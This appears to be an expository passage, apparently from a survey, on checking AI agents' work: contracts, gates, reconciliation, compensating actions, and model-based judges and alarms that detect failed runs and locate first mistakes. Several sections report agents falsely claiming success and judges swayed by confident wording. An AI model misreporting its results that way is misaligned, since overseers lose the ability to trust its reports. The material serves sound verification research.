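A step's contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before the step runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. *Contract2Tool* (2026) distinguishes a contract from a schema, which only describes how to call a tool. The schema for issuing an invoice might require a customer number, and Elena Vasquez's number would satisfy it. A contract could also require the number to belong to the client company.

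Software can enforce such a condition loosely or strictly. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes conditions that a program only states to the model, conditions it tests, and conditions the model cannot break. For invoices, the program might tell the model to bill only companies, check the customer's type before saving, or give the model a menu that lists only companies.

Reconciliation compares totals that should agree, such as the total of approved claims in a personnel system and the total billed in an accounting system. It catches missing, duplicated and mistyped amounts, but not errors that leave the total unchanged, such as a correct amount recorded under the wrong customer.

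Provenance is a record of each value's source, such as the sentence in the task that gave the client's name. It lets a reviewer trace a suspicious value to its origin, but it doesn't show that the source was right or that the agent understood it.

A gate relies on a check to detect errors, and blocks dependent steps until their input passes. In the expense reimbursement, the agent noticed the wrong date but still recorded the payment. A gate would have held the payment until the date was right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a review isn't an effective gate if it records a rejection without stopping the rejected action.

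The wrong customer record would have passed several of these checks:

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | Do the saved fields match what the agent typed? | Passes |
| Identity | Is there a company customer named exactly "Arcturus Digital"? | Fails |
| Weak precondition | Does the invoice have an existing customer number? | Passes |
| Strong precondition | Does that number belong to a company customer? | Fails |
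| Reconciliation | Is the outstanding balance $55,000? | Passes |
| Provenance | Where in the task did the customer's name come from? | Points to the contact person, if someone looks |

A gate would have stopped the invoices only if it relied on one of the two checks that fail.

### Where the expected result comes from

Every check compares a record with an expected result. If the agent that misunderstood the form also writes the expected result, it will probably make the same mistake there. For example, the agent might check for a customer with Elena Vasquez's email address and "Arcturus Digital" in the company field, and the wrong record would pass every time.

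Zhang and colleagues call this self-attestation. In their system, EffectMatch, the user or the application sets the expected result before the agent acts, and a separate component reads what changed. In one test, an untrusted source supplied an expected result that matched the actual changes. The system rejected all 20 such cases when it checked where the expected result came from, and accepted all 20 when the researchers switched that check off.

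An independent expectation can still be wrong. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect or incomplete contract can produce "verified" behaviour that is wrong for the domain. A second model may also confuse people and companies in the same way as the agent. An easy precaution would be to write down the required type and name from the task before opening the form, so that the form's layout can't influence them. This could help when the task is clear and the form is confusing, but not when the agent has misread the task.

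### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost, including the cost of false alarms:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the result is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong results the check detects, and *L* is the extra loss if the error is found later or never. The check costs *c*. It raises a false alarm on a share *a* of correct results, and each false alarm costs *F*.

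Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of results are wrong and a check detects 80% of the errors. The check takes half a minute per result and wrongly flags 2% of correct results, and each false flag takes another five minutes. The average time spent on the check and its false flags is then 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 5, or about 0.6 minutes per result.

| | Customer record (chokepoint) | Closing note (final step) |
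|---|---|---|
| Extra loss if the error stays | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Expected saving from the check | 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes | 0.05 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 minutes |
| Expected cost of the check | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Worth running? | Yes | No |

With these numbers, the check is worthwhile whenever an error would cause a loss of more than about 15 minutes. An error in a final step can easily do more harm than that. If the step sends money to the wrong account, the loss is large even though no later step uses the result. This is consistent with Ro and colleagues' finding that faults in final nodes did the most damage.

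The detection rate *d* has to be the rate for the specific error being checked for. The balance report in the SaaS-Bench run could reveal a wrong amount, but its total contained no information about the customer's type. For an error in the type, *d* was close to zero, so checking the total would have been useless even if it took no effort.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for checks on a step's input, without false alarms. Such checks remove only inherited errors, so they do little if the step itself often goes wrong. In a long chain where each step makes a new error with probability *g* and each check catches an inherited error with probability ρ, the share of wrong results settles at

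*g* / (*g* + ρ − *g*ρ)

If *g* is 2% and nobody checks the results, every result is eventually wrong. Checks that catch half of the inherited errors reduce the share of wrong results to 3.9%, and checks that catch 90% reduce it to 2.2%. Even a mediocre check can therefore help a lot in a long chain. In the model, however, an uncaught error always makes the next result wrong, while in the experiments described earlier it sometimes didn't.

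Spacing matters too. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers an agent that checks its work every *k* steps and redoes the whole segment if the check fails. If the check is perfect, each step fails independently with probability ε, and a check costs as much as *c* steps, the expected cost per completed step is

(*k* + *c*) / (*k*(1 − ε)^*k*)

If each step has a 2% chance of error (ε = 0.02) and each check takes as much work as two steps (*c* = 2), checking after every step takes 3.06 steps' worth of work per completed step. Checking every nine steps takes 1.47, and every 50 steps takes 2.86. This calculation only applies to work that the agent can discard, so a payment may need its own check even if it falls between scheduled checks.

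Results from coding agents also suggest that checking every step is wasteful. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a verifier scored five candidate actions at each step. With the verifier, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks instead of 75.5% and averaged 35.9 steps instead of 46.4, but the total cost was 2.32 times as high.

### Confirming changes with the user

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on steps that change stored data, such as cancelling a booking. These made up 14% to 18% of steps in the paper's runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench customer-service tests.

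When a run had more or fewer data-changing steps than a successful reference run, each step of difference was associated with a 55% to 96% reduction in the odds of success, depending on the model and domain. For steps that only read data, the reduction was 1% to 19% per step.

This comparison partly reflects how the benchmark works. The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so an extra or missing change will often directly make the task fail, while an extra search can't. The measure also doesn't cover what the steps contain, so an agent that creates one customer of the wrong type has still made the right number of changes.

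SABER uses a second model to describe each planned change in plain words and ask the user to confirm it. The second model also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and selects the most relevant parts of the history. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the results on the version that Cuadron and colleagues corrected are more informative:

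| Model | Airline, without → with SABER | Shop, without → with SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Each figure is an average over three runs. The models date from 2025, and the one that gained most had the lowest starting scores.

Confirmation accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate test, Qwen's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7% with confirmation, to 68.0% with reminders, and to 78.7% with both. On the shop tasks, its success rate reached about 81% with either one alone, but only 77.7% with both.

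Claude Sonnet 4 played the user in these trials and could compare each planned change with its instructions, so the confirmation gave the agent information from outside the agent's own reasoning. An agent working alone has nobody to ask, and a busy person may approve requests without reading them. The wording of the request also matters, because a user would probably have said yes if the second model had asked whether to create "the customer Arcturus Digital".

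### Blocking changes that break a rule

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, checked requests against fixed rules instead of asking the user. The airline tools in tau2-bench carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it. Reddy and colleagues added a small program that read the database before each change, blocked requests that broke any of four rules, and returned the reason to the agent.

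The success rate on 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini. A second set of runs gave nearly the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

They also checked whether the reference solution contained the actions that the program had blocked:

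| Rule | Times it blocked an action | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Apply the correct baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation rule produced most of the improvement. Removing it lowered the success rate, whereas removing any other rule raised it. The baggage rule blocked 40 legitimate actions to stop two bad ones, so it would be worth keeping only if those two errors were very serious.

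Such rules help only where the software would otherwise accept a forbidden change. In the shop domain, the tools already reject many of these requests, and the success rate was 62.5% without the rules and 57.8% with them. The difference was within the margin of error, and a bug in the rules explained much of it.

Blocking an action also doesn't tell the agent how to complete the task. On one airline task, the same rule kept blocking GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules from the airline's policy, but they tested them on the same tasks they had used to choose which rules to include. New tasks would be a better test.

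### Comparing every change with an approved result

With EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues compared the full set of changes in a monitored part of the system with an approved result. In a database, EffectMatch carries out the agent's request inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can save or discard together. It saves the changes only if they match the approved result exactly. If they don't match, or if EffectMatch can't determine whether they do, it also blocks the steps that depend on them.

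For 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, the researchers wrote the approved results in advance and planted faults such as a missing change or an altered value. The faults produced a wrong final state in 117 runs. EffectMatch blocked all 117, while a simpler method that discarded work only after a tool error accepted all of them. EffectMatch also saved the correct result in all 36 runs without a fault.

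Checking the result also avoided some false alarms. In 27 runs, the planted fault repeated an action without changing the final state. EffectMatch accepted all 27, but the simpler method rejected 12 because the repeated action had caused an error message.

A perfect score is less surprising when the approved result is exact and the experimenter plants the faults. The trials with live agents provide little evidence about natural mistakes, because the agents produced the right result in all 108 runs, with or without EffectMatch. They do show that the check can accept correct work, although three runs initially failed to save and needed a software fix.

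The comparison added about one millisecond per task in local tests. Writing an exact expected result for every task would probably take much longer. To catch the wrong customer record, the expected result would have to specify that the customer is a company. If it listed only a customer, two invoices and a payment, the comparison would miss the error.

### Designs for contracts and stage gates

Morris and colleagues propose contracts in which each step's postcondition must imply the next step's precondition. For example, if the step that creates a customer guarantees only that some customer exists, but the invoice step requires a company, their design would reject the workflow before anyone ran it. They had not built this part when the clinic pilot took place, so the pilot's 97% success rate is not evidence that contracts help.

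*ToolGate* (2026) tests contracts while the agent works. It updates its own record of the task's state only if a tool's result satisfies the postcondition, and otherwise it tries another tool. But the first tool has already run by then, so if it created an invoice that failed the test, a second tool might create another. This design is therefore safer for searches than for changes to business records.

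Stage gates apply the same idea to larger blocks of work. *UCAgent* (2026) divides the testing of computer-chip designs into 31 stages, and the agent can't start a stage until the previous stage's output has passed its tests. Cao and colleagues propose similar gates between the stages of drug discovery.

A gate can also miss some problems. To find changes to files that no task had declared, the coding workflow in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) compares the files with their state at the start of the round. If an earlier task had permission to change a file, the check can miss a later, unauthorised change to the same file.

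### Repairing the records

Once a check finds an error, the simplest repair may be to correct the source record. If each invoice stores only a link to the customer record, changing the customer's type could correct the invoices too. But an invoice that the agent has already saved as a PDF is a separate copy, so it would still carry the wrong name.

Rollback returns the whole system to an earlier saved state. This works well in a test environment, but in a firm's live accounts it could also erase correct work that other people had done since the save.

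A compensating action is a new operation that offsets an earlier one, such as a credit note that cancels an invoice. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into smaller transactions *T₁*, *T₂*, … and gives each a compensating action *C₁*, *C₂*, …. If the job fails after the third transaction, the system runs *C₃*, *C₂* and *C₁*, in that order.

Compensation for a semantic error can start only after a check detects the error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensating action can also fail, because like any other operation it has its own permissions and dependencies. For example, an agent may be allowed to issue an invoice but not to cancel one.

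Reversing an operation also requires choosing the right compensating action. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a system called SagaLLM relies on a language model to find that action for each operation, which introduces another chance of error. A model that misread the original record might also choose the wrong action to reverse the operation.

Reversing everything is often unnecessary. In bof_032, only the steps that depended on the customer, such as the invoices and the payment, would need correcting or re-running. To find them, the system needs a record of which results each step used. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that when a record turns out to be bad, there is a limited list of effects to repair. Of the 435 works in that survey, only 27 provided any way to roll back changes.

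Re-running a step can create duplicates. If the agent records a $400 payment, loses the connection and tries again, the books may show $800. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but adding a payment usually isn't. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an alternative in which each request has a permanent identifier and the receiving system records completed requests so it can detect repeats. The agent can't do this alone, because the receiving system has to keep the record.

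Some actions cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can unsend an email. The agent can send a correction, but the client has already seen the first message. Two systems therefore hold such actions back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays them until the transaction is ready to commit, and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) delays them until it has validated the combined effects of the whole task. Delaying an email is harder when a later step depends on the reply.

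### Why the final check is still necessary

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark explained why intermediate checks can't replace a final one. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check the data on every link, but a computer may still damage it while reading the disk or copying it in memory. Comparing the finished copy with the original detects damage wherever it occurred.

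"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network that checked data as it moved between machines but not while it was inside them. One faulty machine occasionally swapped two bytes, which gradually corrupted an operating system's source files. The programmers had relied on the network's checks and eventually had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

If an agent forgets an invoice, every record it did create may still pass its own check, because no step exists for the missing one. A later step can also overwrite a result that was correct when the agent checked it. *MOOSEnger* (2026), a system for running physics simulations, distinguishes between having a valid configuration file, running the simulation to completion, and passing a test that the user specified. A simulation can succeed at one of these stages and still fail at the next.

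The final check also has to be independent of the agent's decision to stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a set of 1,750 coding runs in which a model submitted its work every time, but only 44% of the submissions passed outside tests.

The comparison with file copying is limited because a copied file has an original to match exactly, while an agent's final state has to match a written request that someone must interpret. A failed copy is also easy to send again, so Saltzer, Reed and Clark regarded intermediate checks mainly as a way to save time. For an agent, these checks can also prevent damage that a retry won't fix. If the agent will email the invoices, it has to check the customer's identity first, because a check at the end of the run would find a mistake only after the client had received the invoices.

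## Using models to find the error in a run

Checking a stored record requires an expected result, and a firm is unlikely to write one for every task. But the harness records a trajectory for every run, so researchers have tested whether another model can find mistakes by reading it. Such a verifier can detect whether the run failed, locate the first error or identify its cause. A verifier that does one of these well may still do another badly. For example, it may correctly classify a run as failed but pick the wrong step, or pick the right step but misdescribe the mistake.

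### Deciding whether a run failed

Advani tested whether five language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could tell false successes from real ones in customer-service runs. Each model read about 95 runs in which the agent had wrongly claimed success and 105 in which it had succeeded. For each run, the model judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence in that judgment.

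The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The highest score from any judge with any prompt was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Advani also gave three judges the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent had not seen, and the best of them scored 0.632. Advani concludes that judges have the information but don't use it. The specification may have helped slightly, since Sonnet scored 0.576 when it read the whole run and answered a plain question, but with about 200 runs that difference could be chance.

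The judges seem to have relied heavily on wording. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure usually has failed.

Advani reports an even lower AUROC, at most 0.54, on AppWorld, where the judges read only a list of the agent's calls. That test compared false successes with honest failures, so all the runs had failed. A judge that correctly rated them all as failures would have scored 0.5. The low AUROC is therefore not evidence that judges can't detect failure.

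Much simpler programs did better on the customer-service runs. Advani trained classifiers that score a text by its words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rarer ones. On tasks that weren't in the training data, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

Because Advani had labelled the false successes by their wording, the classifiers might just have learned the labelling rule. Two checks make this less likely. Hiding the 30 most important trigger words lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier trained on everything except the closing message still reached 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained only on that message. Both checks split the runs randomly, so the same task could appear in both training and testing.

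The classifiers didn't transfer well between domains. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised one classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. A firm would therefore need to label some of its own runs before using such a classifier.

An AUROC doesn't show how much work a reviewer would have. Suppose 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes, about the share in Advani's data, and a reviewer can inspect 100 runs (a 10% flag rate). At the accuracy Advani measured, the classifier would flag about 50 of the 70 false successes (72%) and about 50 runs that were fine.

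Advani writes that the best judge found only 13% of false successes when flagging the same share of runs, but the comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, a perfect judge limited to flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this mix, so the classifier's advantage on that measure stands.

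### Newer judges

Rahman and colleagues tested six stronger judges on TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs drawn from the failure study described earlier. The judges had to decide whether a run contained a mistake. Rahman and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) and recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flags).

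| Type of run | Runs with a mistake | Best judge's F1 | F1 from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 51% | 69.9% (GPT-5.5) | 67.5% |
| Command line | 75% | 88.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 85.7% |
| Biological data | 37% | 80.0% (GPT-5.5) | 54.3% |

The last column gives the score of a program that flags every run, which follows from the mix of runs with and without a mistake. On software repairs and command-line tasks, the best judge scored only about two and a half points higher than that program, which makes the first two results much less impressive. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 92% of the command-line runs with a mistake, but its precision implies that it also flagged about half of the runs without one.

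Rahman and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as too suspicious and Opus 4.6 as too lenient. That fits the software repairs, where GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the runs with a mistake and Opus 4.6 caught 32%, but not the command-line tasks, where Opus 4.6 was quick to flag runs. A firm therefore couldn't correct for these biases with one fixed adjustment per judge.

### Alarms during a run

Checking a run after it ends is too late to stop an email or a payment. Kumar and colleagues built CURA, an alarm that works while an agent is still operating a desktop. It uses information the harness already has, such as screenshots, the agent's written reasoning and the amount of text it generates, so it makes no extra calls to a language model.

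At each step *t*, CURA combines six signals into a score *Sₜ*. The score is higher when the agent writes more than usual, when the next screenshot is unlike what successful runs would lead to, or when the reasoning contains phrases such as "going in circles". CURA then updates a running total:

*Wₜ* = max(0, *Wₜ₋₁* + *Sₜ* − 0.5)

If the first three scores are 0.3, 2.0 and 1.5, the total goes from 0 to 1.5 to 2.5. Ordinary steps bring the total back down, so one odd step rarely matters, but a long stretch of them does. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold θ.

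Kumar and colleagues set θ using successful runs that they had kept out of the rest of the training. They start with a threshold so high that almost nothing reaches it, then lower it in small steps. At each step, they use a statistical test to check whether they can rule out a false-alarm rate above a chosen limit, α. They keep the last threshold that passes.

With α at 10%, they can be 95% confident that the alarm will go off in no more than 10% of successful runs like those used for calibration. The remaining 5% allows for an unlucky choice of calibration runs. The guarantee doesn't cover failed runs, so CURA could miss every failure without violating it, and a run that raises no alarm may still be wrong. The guarantee also holds only while the agent and its tasks stay similar to those in the calibration runs. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model and kept the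 old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

At the 10% setting, the alarm went off in 42.3% of failed runs and 6.6% of successful ones, so about 60% of alarms were correct. In failed runs, it went off a median of 31 steps before the end. A stricter test used successful runs that were not used to set the threshold. In that test, the alarm caught 41% of failures, while alarms based only on the amount of text or the number of steps caught 34%, a difference of about five of the 71 failures.

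CURA did best on tasks involving several applications, where it caught 61% of the failures. It caught 22% of browser failures and none of those in the media player or the document editor. The failed runs it missed tended to be short, to have little repetition, and to end with the agent confidently claiming success.

In the SaaS-Bench run with the wrong customer record, the agent struggled with the list of names for twelve steps, which might have set off such an alarm. But the trigger would have been the struggle rather than the customer's type, so an agent that entered the same names without difficulty would not have set it off.

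Kumar and colleagues also tested what to do after an alarm. They reran 70 tasks that the agent had failed, and when the alarm went off, Claude Opus 5 inspected the run and could correct the agent or make it replan. With α at 20%, the alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and the agent completed 23 of the 70 tasks. It also completed 23 when all 70 were rerun with Opus 5 as the planner from the start.

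The agent might have solved some of these tasks on a second attempt without help. Kumar and colleagues did not test giving the same help at random moments, so the experiment doesn't show how much the timing of the alarm mattered. The interventions also had a downside, because 8 of 46 tasks that the agent had originally solved failed when the researchers reran them under the same arrangement. Overall, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305 out of 361.

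### Locating the first mistake

An engineer who knows only that a run failed doesn't know what to fix. In the second part of TRAVERSE, the judges had to name the step that human annotators had marked as the first mistake. The figures in brackets count answers within three steps of that mistake.

| Judge | Software repair | Command line | Biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% (48.7%) | 32.3% (53.5%) | 63.2% (79.0%) |
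| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% (45.8%) | 29.9% (53.2%) | 57.9% (81.6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% (30.7%) | 32.2% (54.2%) | 50.0% (81.6%) |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 19.1% (32.4%) | 22.7% (39.9%) | 52.6% (84.2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% (31.5%) | 27.7% (46.8%) | 36.8% (84.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% (17.3%) | 24.6% (41.9%) | 39.5% (76.3%) |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the software or command-line runs. They did better on the biological analyses, but there were only 38 of those runs, and they were much shorter. Those that contained a mistake averaged 12 steps. The annotators of those analyses also saw suggestions from a model. Rahman and colleagues told them to check each step themselves, but the suggestions could still have made their labels closer to what models tend to answer.

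Part of the difficulty lies in the first task, because a judge can't locate a mistake in a run it considers correct. Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the software runs that contained a mistake. In the runs it flagged, it picked the right step about 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27%. Its score of 7.2% is therefore very low mostly because it missed so many failures.

### Training a small verifier

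Rahman and colleagues suspected that models could learn to locate mistakes from good examples. They trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 annotated software and command-line runs. Gemini 3 Flash was given the human labels and explained why each step was right or wrong. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations, then wrote its own analyses and was rewarded when they matched the labels.

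Designing the reward was harder than it sounds, because most steps are correct. Let *R*c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and *R*i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If the reward were the average of the two, calling every step correct would earn 0.5 without finding a single mistake. Rahman and colleagues multiplied them instead. For a run with a mistake, the reward is

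*r* = 0.7 × *R*c × *R*i + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Suppose a run has 20 correct steps and 4 wrong ones. An analysis that accurately labels 18 of the correct steps and 2 of the wrong ones earns 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3, or about 0.62. Calling every step correct earns nothing, and calling every step wrong earns only the 0.3 for the verdict. Scout can learn from the verdict reward before it can find individual mistakes.

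Scout earns the full reward on a run without mistakes by labelling every step as correct. But the training method compares several analyses of the same run, so on a run with a mistake, any analysis that found one would score higher than an analysis that labelled every step as correct.

According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, and it could still locate mistakes in the biological analyses, which were absent from its training. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task:

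| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout led by about five of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, and most of Scout's training runs came from command-line work. On the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, it was only three tasks ahead of Gemini 3 Flash.

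These gains show that Scout can rank whole runs, but they provide little evidence about the value of locating errors, because the researchers chose among attempts using Scout's estimate of the probability that each run was correct, not its prediction of where the error occurred. The approach also requires running the task several times and being able to discard the attempts not chosen. In a live accounting system, five attempts at billing a client could leave five sets of invoices, unless each ran in its own copy of the system.

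### Scoring each step along the graph

Correctly identifying a faulty step may not explain a failure, because that step may have inherited its error from an earlier one. *AgentEval*, published in April 2026, uses the dependency graph to separate root errors from inherited ones.

The system turns a finished trajectory into a graph and evaluates each step after the steps it depends on. A judge (GPT-4o) receives the results that the step used and scores its output from 1 to 5. A score below a threshold, usually 3, counts as a failure. If a failed step directly depends on other failed steps, the system treats its failure as inherited from the one with the lowest score. Otherwise, it marks the step as a root cause. A separate call then assigns the failure to a category, such as a wrong parameter or a missing step.

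In the small accounting job from the beginning, suppose the customer record scores 2, the first invoice 2 and the payment 4. The customer record is the root, and the invoice's failure is inherited from it. If the judge generously gave the customer record a 3, the invoice would become the root instead.

The main test used 150 runs from customer service, data analysis and document processing, with agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Human experts had rated 195 of the 987 steps as failing.

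| Method | Failing steps found | Root cause identified |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the final step | 41% | not applicable |
| Judge scores every step, without the graph | 67% | 38% |
| Judge scores every step, with the graph | 89% | 72% |

The 41% figure is low because the judge was given only the last step, so it could flag an earlier failure only if that failure showed in the final output. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge would determine whether a whole run failed. The comparison between 67% and 89% is fairer because both versions used the same judge and scoring instructions. The graph probably helps by giving the judge the earlier results that matter to each step.

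Across 450 runs, *AgentEval* classed 535 of 847 step failures (63%) as inherited. It counted a failure as inherited whenever a step it directly depended on also scored badly. If an agent attached an invoice to the wrong customer and also typed the wrong amount, this rule would count the invoice as one inherited failure, even though the wrong amount was a separate mistake. In a stronger check on 30 runs, *AgentEval* replaced the supposed root cause with a correct result and scored the later steps again. Their scores improved in 26 runs, although this may partly reflect how the judge responds to better context.

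The workflows were also short, averaging four to six steps. On software-repair runs from another benchmark, the system still found 78% of failing steps but only 52% of root causes.

### Tracing one failure back

In *AgentEval*, a failure can pass only between neighbouring steps that both scored badly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible method for runs already known to have failed. A language model first maps how steps use one another's results, including ordinary links such as a request and its reply. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what later steps did with it, and chooses the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

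In one example, a team of agents had to count the films appearing in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved a ranking table at step 12, and another agent compared the two rankings at step 16. At step 19, the team answered five films, but the correct answer was six.

The error is visible at step 19, but that step only repeated the count from step 16. The table from step 12 was correct, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. The agent at step 16 had put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*, which appeared in both rankings. DeFA therefore identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators had. Without the link back to step 12, a judge might have blamed the browsing agent for a bad table.

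On the 184 failed runs in Who&When, the corpus this example comes from, DeFA identified the marked step in 52.7% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods using the same model. When Deng and colleagues kept the same list of suspicious steps but removed the links between them, accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the links seem to help with choosing the root, not just with finding candidates. In the longest runs, of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA was right only 17.2% of the time.

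It did much better on 300 text-based runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, naming an accepted step in up to 80.3% of them. But researchers had planted the errors in those runs. Even a judge that read the whole run once and named a step was right about 70% of the time, compared with 15% to 18% on the original corpus. Methods may therefore score much higher on planted errors than they would on an agent's own mistakes.

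Naming the kind of mistake was harder than finding it. DeFA chose the right category in 34% to 41% of the same 300 runs, depending on the model.

### Several errors and user complaints

A run can contain more than one error. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph whose nodes are kinds of error instead of steps. The graph records which kinds tend to come before others and make them more likely. A judge model first lists the errors it finds in a run, then checks again for the kinds that often follow them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of question-answering runs, this raised the F1 score for naming kinds of error from 33.5% to 42.1%, but accuracy in locating them fell from 35.7% to 30.2%.

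Hou and colleagues tested some of the graph's arrows by repairing the first error and having a model continue the run to see whether the second error still occurred. They left all the tool results unchanged, so the test could detect an error spreading through the agent's reasoning but not through a stored record.

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces an error back from a complaint. In the paper's illustration, an agent assumes at step 5 that a parameter is 40, reuses the value at step 12 and gives the user a wrong result at step 20. The user asks why it used 40 when the configuration specifies 42. SIRCA labels step 5 as the origin and has a model judge whether a hypothetical repair there would resolve the problem. Because SIRCA doesn't rerun the agent, an incorrect prediction about the repair can go unnoticed.

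On 50 telecommunications runs with real complaints, SIRCA found an average of 36% of the marked causes. Only about 20% of the steps it blamed were marked causes, a slightly lower share than for two simpler methods. A complaint helps most when it identifies the wrong value, as in the illustration, but a client who receives a well-formed invoice in the wrong name may not complain.

### Which methods can act in time

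| Method | When researchers used it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CURA | During the run | Successful runs by the same agent |
| Advani's classifiers | After the run | Labelled runs from the same domain |
| Scout | After the run | The full trajectory, and several attempts if it is to choose among them |
| *AgentEval* | After the run | A trajectory that it can turn into a graph |
| EDGE | After the run | A collection of runs with labelled errors |
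| DeFA | After a known failure | The full trajectory |
| SIRCA | After a complaint or known failure | The trajectory and a description of the problem |

Only CURA raised alarms during a run. The classifiers take about a millisecond, so a harness could use one to hold back a completion report, but this wouldn't prevent earlier damage. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier like Scout could flag mistakes as they happen, but they didn't test this.

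The other methods would lose some of their evidence in a live run. DeFA, for example, uses later steps to see whether the agent corrected a mistake or built on it. *AgentEval*, by contrast, scores each step using only earlier results and takes about two seconds per step. It could probably score a step before the next one begins, if the harness already had the dependency graph.

### When the stored record is wrong

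Suppose two agents write identical accounts of creating a customer, but one saved the customer as a company and the other as an individual. A judge that reads only the accounts can't tell the two apart, however capable it is. Over many runs, it might still detect failures better than chance by learning how accounts of failed runs tend to be worded, as Advani's classifiers did, but it can't confirm that any particular record is correct.

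A full trajectory contains more than the agent's account. In the run with the wrong customer record, it included the label in the balance report, which could have revealed the error to a judge that knew how BigCapital classifies customers. But a judge may still miss an error when it has the evidence. When Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tool results, the best judge's AUROC was 0.605.

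In the expense reimbursement run, the agent began to correct the wrong date but never checked it again. A judge couldn't tell from the trajectory whether the bill was now correct, but it could detect the missing check and have the harness reopen the bill.
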